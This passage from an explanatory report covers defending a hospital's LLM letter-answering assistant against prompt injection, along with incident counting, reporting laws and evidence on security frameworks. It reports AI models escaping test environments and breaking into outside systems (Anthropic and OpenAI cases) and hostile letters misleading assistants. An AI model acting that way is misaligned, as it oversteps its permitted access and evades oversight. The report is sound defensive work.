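Software should check all of this as it arrives. Refused requests for other patients' records are a particularly useful signal because they should be rare. The hospital can also add a record for an invented patient. No real letter concerns that patient, so any attempt to open the record raises an alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar live check for tests. When a classifier flags an attempt to escape the test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

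A security specialist who did not build the assistant should read the alerts every day. Omissions don't trigger alerts, so a clinician should also compare a sample of letters with their replies. At 400 letters a day, a weekly sample of 20 covers only 1% of them. It would be better to draw most of the sample from new senders and from letters that mention an allergy.

Reviewers also have to know where all the logs are. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The larger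 search found nothing else as serious. Hostile letters in the logs could mislead an LLM reviewer, as they could an automated judge.

Under the GDPR, the hospital must not log more personal data than it needs, and it must restrict access to the logs and delete them when it no longer needs them. The law doesn't set a number of days. A hospital that deleted everything after 30 days could not have investigated an error that took 72 days to find, and planted text in a patient's record may go unnoticed for just as long. One reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for six months and, after that, keep only the record numbers, versions and times. Those still count as personal data if they can be linked to a patient. Approval times also reveal how individual doctors work, so the hospital should tell doctors why it collects these times and should not use the data to discipline them.

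### Restoring a known good state

If the hospital finds that a letter has misled the assistant, it should first switch the assistant off, cancel its tokens and go back to writing replies by hand. It should save the logs before changing anything. Staff can then look for other letters from the same source and for any copy of the planted text in patients' records or the assistant's memory.

Next, the hospital restores the system prompt, tool code, settings and memory from copies made before the first hostile letter arrived, which may have been long before anyone discovered the attack. It can return to the earlier version of the model only if the supplier still offers it.

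The hospital must then check that the restoration worked. Cline had checked that its exposed key was replaced by looking at a management page, which showed no active keys but did not list the exposed one. It now tests the old key directly. Cline also compared the altered release with the previous one file by file and traced every version published during the exposure to an authorised source. The hospital could compare its restored files with the saved copies, try the cancelled tokens, and send the hostile letter again in the test copy.

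None of this recalls replies already sent, so the hospital has to review those from the affected period and contact patients whose care may have suffered.

### What incident data can show

One well-documented incident proves that an attack path works outside a laboratory and shows which controls failed. Counts of incidents are much harder to interpret. The number of reports $R$ depends on

$$R = N \times i \times d \times r$$

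where $N$ is the number of systems in use, $i$ the average number of incidents per system, $d$ the share that somebody detects and $r$ the share of those that somebody reports. A database usually supplies only $R$. If reports triple in a year while the number of systems quadruples, and detection and reporting stay the same, incidents per system have fallen by a quarter.

Incident detection and reporting vary over time and between organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Without that disclosure, Anthropic's incidents might have stayed unknown for longer. An organisation that reads its logs will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, and so look less secure.

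Anthropic's reviews include the total number of runs, which is rare. The first scan found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, compared with nine in 43 at the AI Security Institute. The models, tasks and internet access all differed, so the gap doesn't measure a difference in safety.

Definitions also vary. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production system, but report no known victims. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes a case in which the attacker allegedly used an AI agent as a tool, so it provides little evidence about the security of organisations' own assistants. For Cline, LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Its title gives this figure as the number of machines,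 although one machine can download a package several times.

### Databases and reporting duties

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of each case. Its entry on Cline includes accounts from the company, the researcher and security firms, so readers can compare them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels events as incidents or hazards and adds AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September but covers events between April and July, so anyone using that date to count incidents by month would put them in the wrong month. Both sources depend largely on what becomes public.

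The CVE catalogue lists flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so it has an entry for EchoLeak. The case studies in MITRE ATLAS are more useful for planning tests than for counting incidents.

Incident reports required by law go to authorities and usually stay confidential. The duty to report depends on the harm, and none of the main criteria cover whether a prompt injection caused it.

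| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2 | A significant incident in an essential or important organisation | 24 hours for an early warning |
| DORA | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
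| HIPAA | A breach of unsecured patient data | 60 days to tell the patients |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days in general, less for the gravest cases |

A leaked record would normally fall under the GDPR, but an attack that removed an allergy from a reply might not if nobody saw or altered data they shouldn't have and the assistant is not a high-risk system. The hospital should report the attack through its patient-safety system anyway. A near miss that a doctor caught would probably trigger no legal duty, although reporting it could warn every other hospital with a similar assistant.

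### A common incident record

A shared record would let hospitals, suppliers and regulators compare such cases. It should contain at least the following.

| Field | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Flaw, near miss, successful attack, or error without an attacker | A flaw found by researchers does not get counted as a breach |
| The system's role in the event: target, tool or source of the error | Attacks that use AI stay separate from attacks on it |
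| Model version, tools, permissions and active safeguards | Other operators can tell whether their systems are similar |
| The route by which the text entered, with an ATLAS or NIST attack number and its edition | Testers can reproduce the attack |
| Each control that should have stopped it, and why it failed | Operators learn what to repair |
| Harm in plain units, such as records disclosed or patients injured | "Minimal impact" means different things to different organisations |
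| Dates of the start, discovery, containment and report | Slow detection becomes visible |
| The number of systems exposed and tasks handled in the same period | Readers can calculate a rate |
| The evidence and who checked it | A company's own account stays distinct from an outside investigation |
| The repair, and the result of repeating the attack | Readers can see whether the repair worked |

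The hospital could easily supply the number of tasks, since it knows how many letters it receives. A report of three near misses is far more informative if it also says that they occurred among 100,000 letters.

Publishing every field at once could help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The full record should therefore go first to a body that can warn other operators in confidence, and a public version should follow once the flaw is fixed. That body also needs a publication deadline, because Cline left a private warning unanswered for over a month and acted within half an hour once the warning was public.

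## Do security frameworks reduce harm?

A shared incident record could help hospitals learn from each other's attacks, but it would not by itself show whether hospitals that follow EN 304 223 suffer fewer of them. People who recommend a framework often run three claims together: it covers the known risks, organisations apply it, and applying it lowers their losses. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a weak link anywhere limits the benefit. If $c$ is the share of losses that come from risks the framework covers, $a$ the share of organisations that apply it, and $e$ the fraction by which applying it cuts those losses, total losses fall by roughly

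$$c \times a \times e$$

as long as losses are spread evenly across organisations. A framework could cover the risks behind 90% of losses and halve those losses for everyone who applied it. If only one organisation in ten did so, the total would fall by 4.5%.

### Comparing frameworks with lists of risks

A framework's coverage of risks is the easiest thing to study, because researchers need only the documents. In an early study, *From COBIT to ISO 42001*, McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024) compared four frameworks: a draft of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, COBIT 2019, ISO 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001. They chose seven areas of security work, such as incident response and staff training, and judged whether each framework passed or failed on the risks LLMs bring to each area. NIST's draft passed in one area, COBIT and ISO 27001 in two each, and ISO/IEC 42001 in four.

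The researchers rated the frameworks and then had GPT-4 and Claude check the ratings. If either model disagreed, they started again, and they repeated this until both models agreed. Two outside experts then reviewed the result. The models' agreement doesn't show how clear-cut the ratings were, because the procedure required it.

Some of the ratings look inconsistent. ISO 27001 passed on staff training although its training control has no instructions specific to LLMs, while NIST's draft failed on training because it had none. The paper also uses the 2013 edition's numbers for several ISO 27001 controls, although it set out to rate the 2022 edition. Its list of risks includes misleading content, bias and outdated training data but not prompt injection, so a framework could have passed in all seven areas without helping the hospital against a hostile letter. The scores are now mostly of historical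 interest because NIST published the final version of its framework two days after the paper appeared.

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gaps in three documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data regulator, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read every line and flagged 136 passages that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. They agreed closely on what to flag, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Four industry experts then checked some of the concerns, and a concern passed only if at least three experts accepted it.

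According to the abstract, the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". The figure measures something else:

$$\frac{\text{flagged concerns rated high or extremely high}}{\text{all flagged concerns}}$$

The denominator is the number of faults the researchers found in the text, not the number of known risks. A document with one fault would score 100% if the researchers rated that fault severe, while a document with 100 faults, 50 of them severe, would score 50%.

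The paper's percentages are also inconsistent. Its discussion gives 56.41% for the same NIST framework, and its counts of severe concerns produce different percentages for all three documents.

| Document | Flagged concerns | Severe concerns | Share by these counts | Share the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69%, or 56% in the discussion |
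| UK data protection toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

The differences may arise because the paper sorts concerns by a matrix in one place and by a numerical score in another. The counts for the three documents are almost equal, so they give little support to the claim that the UK toolkit has the largest gap. The individual criticisms are more useful than the percentages. For instance, the researchers point out that the NIST framework does not define "acceptable limits", so two organisations could follow the same sentence and do different things.

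Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) wrote *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* for Eticas, an AI auditing company. To find out what the company's catalogue of 70 risks left out, they compared it with the twelve risk areas in NIST's Generative AI Profile. They found that it covered seven directly, four partially, and one, intellectual property, not at all. Using an outside list was sensible because a table built only from the catalogue's own categories could not show which ones were missing. OWASP's crosswalk has a similar limit, since it can reveal gaps only for the vulnerabilities on its four lists.

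Eticas's own auditors did the mapping, and an outsider might have given fewer "partial" ratings. Only one of NIST's twelve areas is information security, so the count provides little information about attacks. The paper also has an example of the gap between coverage and protection. Eticas matched the risk of leaking personal data to seven outside frameworks, a mapping that doesn't depend on how often a model leaks. It then used published test results for an early version of GPT-4, in which testers put an email address in the model's input and tried to get it out again. The model disclosed the address in none of the trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, in 51% when it contained one, and in 84% when it contained three.

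### What surveys reveal about adoption

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed businesses, charities and educational institutions between August and December 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). According to a summary by Northern Ireland's business advice service, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and 24% of those had security measures in place for its risks. That is about 7% of all businesses.

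The gap may be slightly less alarming than it looks, because businesses that are only considering AI have no AI systems to protect yet. But having some measures is much easier than applying a whole framework, so probably well under 24% of businesses that use AI follow a document like EN 304 223.

Ordinary cybersecurity gives some idea of how far to trust such answers. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of control: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection, and prompt security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites a 2023 survey in which 42% of medium-sized businesses and 61% of large ones reported having all five. Only about 13% of medium-sized businesses and 31% of large ones held a certificate. Many of the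 uncertified businesses that reported having all five controls may have had them, but the scheme's assessors had not checked.

A certificate can rest largely on self-reporting. For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation fills in an assessment and an assessor reviews it. The Plus level adds independent tests. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, certification bodies awarded 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025.

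Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held a Cyber Essentials certificate, and 516 that never had. When asked which other security schemes they used, some named schemes that are not about security. Several named ISO 9001, a quality management standard, and one named "Carbon Neutral". Organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their security as the certified ones, although 72% of them used no security scheme. Of 53 organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

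These answers suggest that a manager who reports having no protection for AI is probably right, but one who reports following a framework may never have seen the settings. Surveys would be more reliable if their questions covered facts that somebody can look up, such as whether the organisation's assistant has its own account, or the date of the last adaptive test.

### Fewer insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

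None of the three coverage studies followed organisations to see whether they suffered fewer attacks, and there has been little time to measure the effects of the newest AI security standards. EN 304 223 is a year old, and ISO/IEC 27090 came out less than two months ago. Cyber Essentials has been running for a decade, so it is a useful guide to what such evidence can look like. However, McIntosh and colleagues cite several critics who found little evidence that even ordinary security frameworks improve outcomes.

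Pye Tait Consulting describes two early studies of Cyber Essentials by Such and colleagues. The first, in 2015, examined 200 flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet and found that the five controls dealt with 99% of them. The second, in 2019, looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms. Of the 137 flaws that affected at least one firm, the controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%. Both studies counted flaws, so they cannot show how many attacks or losses the controls prevented.

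Insurance claims measure losses more directly than survey answers do, and they are better evidence because an insurer has a reason to check each claim before paying it. Among organisations with the same cyber insurance policy, those with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims, according to 2022 data from the National Cyber Security Centre. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, gave a figure of 92% and said "we can now prove" that the scheme has an effect. The claims data doesn't prove this, because organisations mostly choose whether to get a certificate.

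The problem is selection bias, which arises when the people who choose a treatment already differ from those who don't. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 11% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that a certificate changes nothing. If 90% of certified firms are careful, but only 10% of the rest, the yearly claim rates are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{certified:}\quad & 0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 11\% = 2\% \\ \text{uncertified:}\quad & 0.1 \times 1\% + 0.9 \times 11\% = 10\%\end{aligned}$$

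Certified firms make 80% fewer claims in this example, although the certificate has not prevented a single one.

Real firms are unlikely to divide so sharply, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but there are signs that it explains some of it. Pye Tait Consulting asked certificate holders how far they would have put each kind of control in place without the scheme, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, these answers suggest that the scheme changed little, though Pye Tait suspects that some respondents were overconfident. Selection is a weaker explanation for the 35% who said they first got a certificate mainly because government contracts required it, since firms that had no real choice are less likely to have been unusually careful beforehand.

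Pye Tait's evaluation could not show whether certification reduces harm because it did not measure incidents. Pye Tait judged that attacks were too rare and that organisations were too reluctant to disclose them. The evaluation also did not match certified firms with similar uncertified ones. The certified firms received the survey mostly through the companies that had assessed them, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations contacted by phone took part. When Pye Tait asked certificate holders whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage risk from suppliers, 8% said yes, 35% said no, and 57% couldn't tell.

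National trends are also weak evidence of whether security frameworks reduce harm. DSIT's *Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey Wave Five* follows the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities from year to year, partly to find out which practices lead to fewer incidents. ISMS.online's *Closing the resilience gap*, a summary by a software vendor, reports that between the fourth and fifth rounds the share of organisations adhering to Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30%, while the share with an incident rose from 79% to 82%. Attacks may have increased for everyone, so these figures don't show that the scheme causes incidents. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare organisations that adopted the scheme with those that didn't over the same period.

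IBM's 2026 report on data breaches draws on about 600 organisations, and FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* notes that all of them had suffered a breach. Such a sample can show which breaches cost more, but not whether a framework makes a breach less likely, because it includes no organisations that avoided one.

Cyber Essentials probably prevents some losses, but nobody knows how many. The hospital should not expect an 80% reduction from an AI framework, because Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common, unsophisticated attacks on ordinary software. A security update can permanently fix a known flaw in that software, but a model trained to resist one hostile letter may still follow the same instruction when it is reworded. The evidence applies best to the assistant's separate account and restricted lookup tool, which are familiar access controls.

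### How large a study would have to be

Suppose that 4% of organisations with an LLM assistant have a serious incident each year, and that researchers want to know whether a framework cuts this to 2%. They compare one group that applies the framework with an equally large group that doesn't. By the usual convention, the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (its *power*), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of organisations needed in each group is

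$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.04 and 0.02, $n$ is about 1,140, or 2,280 organisations in all. The researchers could expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other.

Studies of rarer incidents must be larger. If the framework halved the yearly rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, each group would need about 11,700 organisations. A single hospital that adopts EN 304 223 and has no incident for a year has learned almost nothing about the standard's effect, because at a 4% yearly rate it would have had a 96% chance of avoiding an incident anyway.

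Counting departments instead of hospitals would not solve the problem, because departments in the same hospital share a model, a network and a security team. A flaw in one department is usually present in the others.

### Four ways to get better evidence

A hospital can run a useful trial by itself if it measures something more common than serious incidents. For example, it could test whether a checklist beside the draft helps doctors notice missing facts. It would add faulty drafts to the queue, as in its earlier tests, and have software randomly choose which ones appear with the checklist. If doctors catch 70% of the faults without the checklist and the hospital hopes for 85% with it, the same formula gives about 118 faulty drafts per group. At ten a day, the trial would take about five weeks.

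Random assignment removes selection bias, because careful doctors see drafts of both kinds. The trial might underestimate the benefit if using the checklist leads doctors to read more carefully even without it. Randomising a control whose absence would plainly endanger patients would be wrong, so every draft should go through the restricted lookup tool. If the hospital assigned a control to only some departments, an attacker might move to the unprotected ones, which would make the control look better than it is.

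For a whole framework, a fairer method is staggered adoption. A health service that can train only a few hospitals at a time could draw lots to decide which go first. Every hospital gets the framework eventually, and until then the ones still waiting serve as the comparison. Say the yearly incident rate falls from 4% to 3% in the hospitals that went first, while it rises from 4% to 5% in those still waiting. The estimated effect is

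$$(3\% - 4\%) - (5\% - 4\%) = -2 \text{ percentage points}$$

A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown only half of that, because attacks were increasing everywhere. An outside team should count incidents the same way at every hospital, since better logs alone would raise the count.

Insurers could produce results sooner because they already hold years of claims. They could match each organisation that follows a framework with one that doesn't but has the same size, sector, insurance policy and claims history. For AI, they would also have to match organisations by what their assistants can do, because an attack on an assistant that only answers questions about opening hours would do less harm than an attack on one that can open patient records.

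Matching can't remove differences that the insurer never recorded, such as how careful the managers are. One check is to compare claims that the framework could not have affected. If organisations that follow an AI security framework also make 30% fewer claims for burst pipes, their managers are probably more careful in general, and the framework probably doesn't explain all of the difference in cyber claims. Another check is to look separately at firms that adopted a framework only because a contract required it.

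All these comparisons depend on knowing who really applies the framework, so some organisations should have two audits by teams that don't see each other's results. The simple share of matching verdicts can mislead. If each team passes 90% of organisations and they agree on 90%, that sounds excellent, but two teams that passed 90% at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

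$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

That is hardly better than the 0.41 that Huang and colleagues measured when two assessors scored the same software projects.

Poor audits also make a working framework look less effective. If auditors misclassify 20% of the organisations in each group, true incident rates of 4% and 2% appear as 3.6% and 2.4%. The study then needs about 3,170 organisations per group instead of 1,140. Paying for a second audit of a sample could be much cheaper than recruiting 4,000 more organisations across the two groups.

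### When attackers change faster than the studies

A two-year study of a particular LLM filter or model would describe attacks that nobody uses any more. Adaptive attackers broke most of the published defences that researchers retested, and suppliers replace models within months. By the time a trial of one filter had followed 2,280 organisations for a year, few of them might still be using it.

The objection is much weaker for limits that don't depend on recognising an attack, such as the restricted lookup tool, so evidence about them should last for years. Researchers can also study a practice instead of a product. For example, a trial could compare hospitals that repeat adaptive tests monthly with hospitals that repeat them yearly, while letting both groups change their filters at any time.

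Researchers can still compare groups when attacks change, because both groups in a trial with random assignment or staggered adoption face the attacks in use that quarter. The size of the effect may change, so researchers have to measure it repeatedly. Medical researchers do this with flu vaccines, estimating their effectiveness again each season because the virus changes.

It is harder to decide what to do before any results arrive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends setting security requirements before vulnerable systems are in wide use and reviewing them regularly as attacks change. Waiting for a perfect trial would leave hospitals without guidance. But a standards body that issues requirements based on expert judgement could mark those with the least evidence, and a government that pays for hospitals to adopt them could choose at random which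 hospitals go first. The results would then be ready when the committee next revises the requirements and has to decide which to keep.
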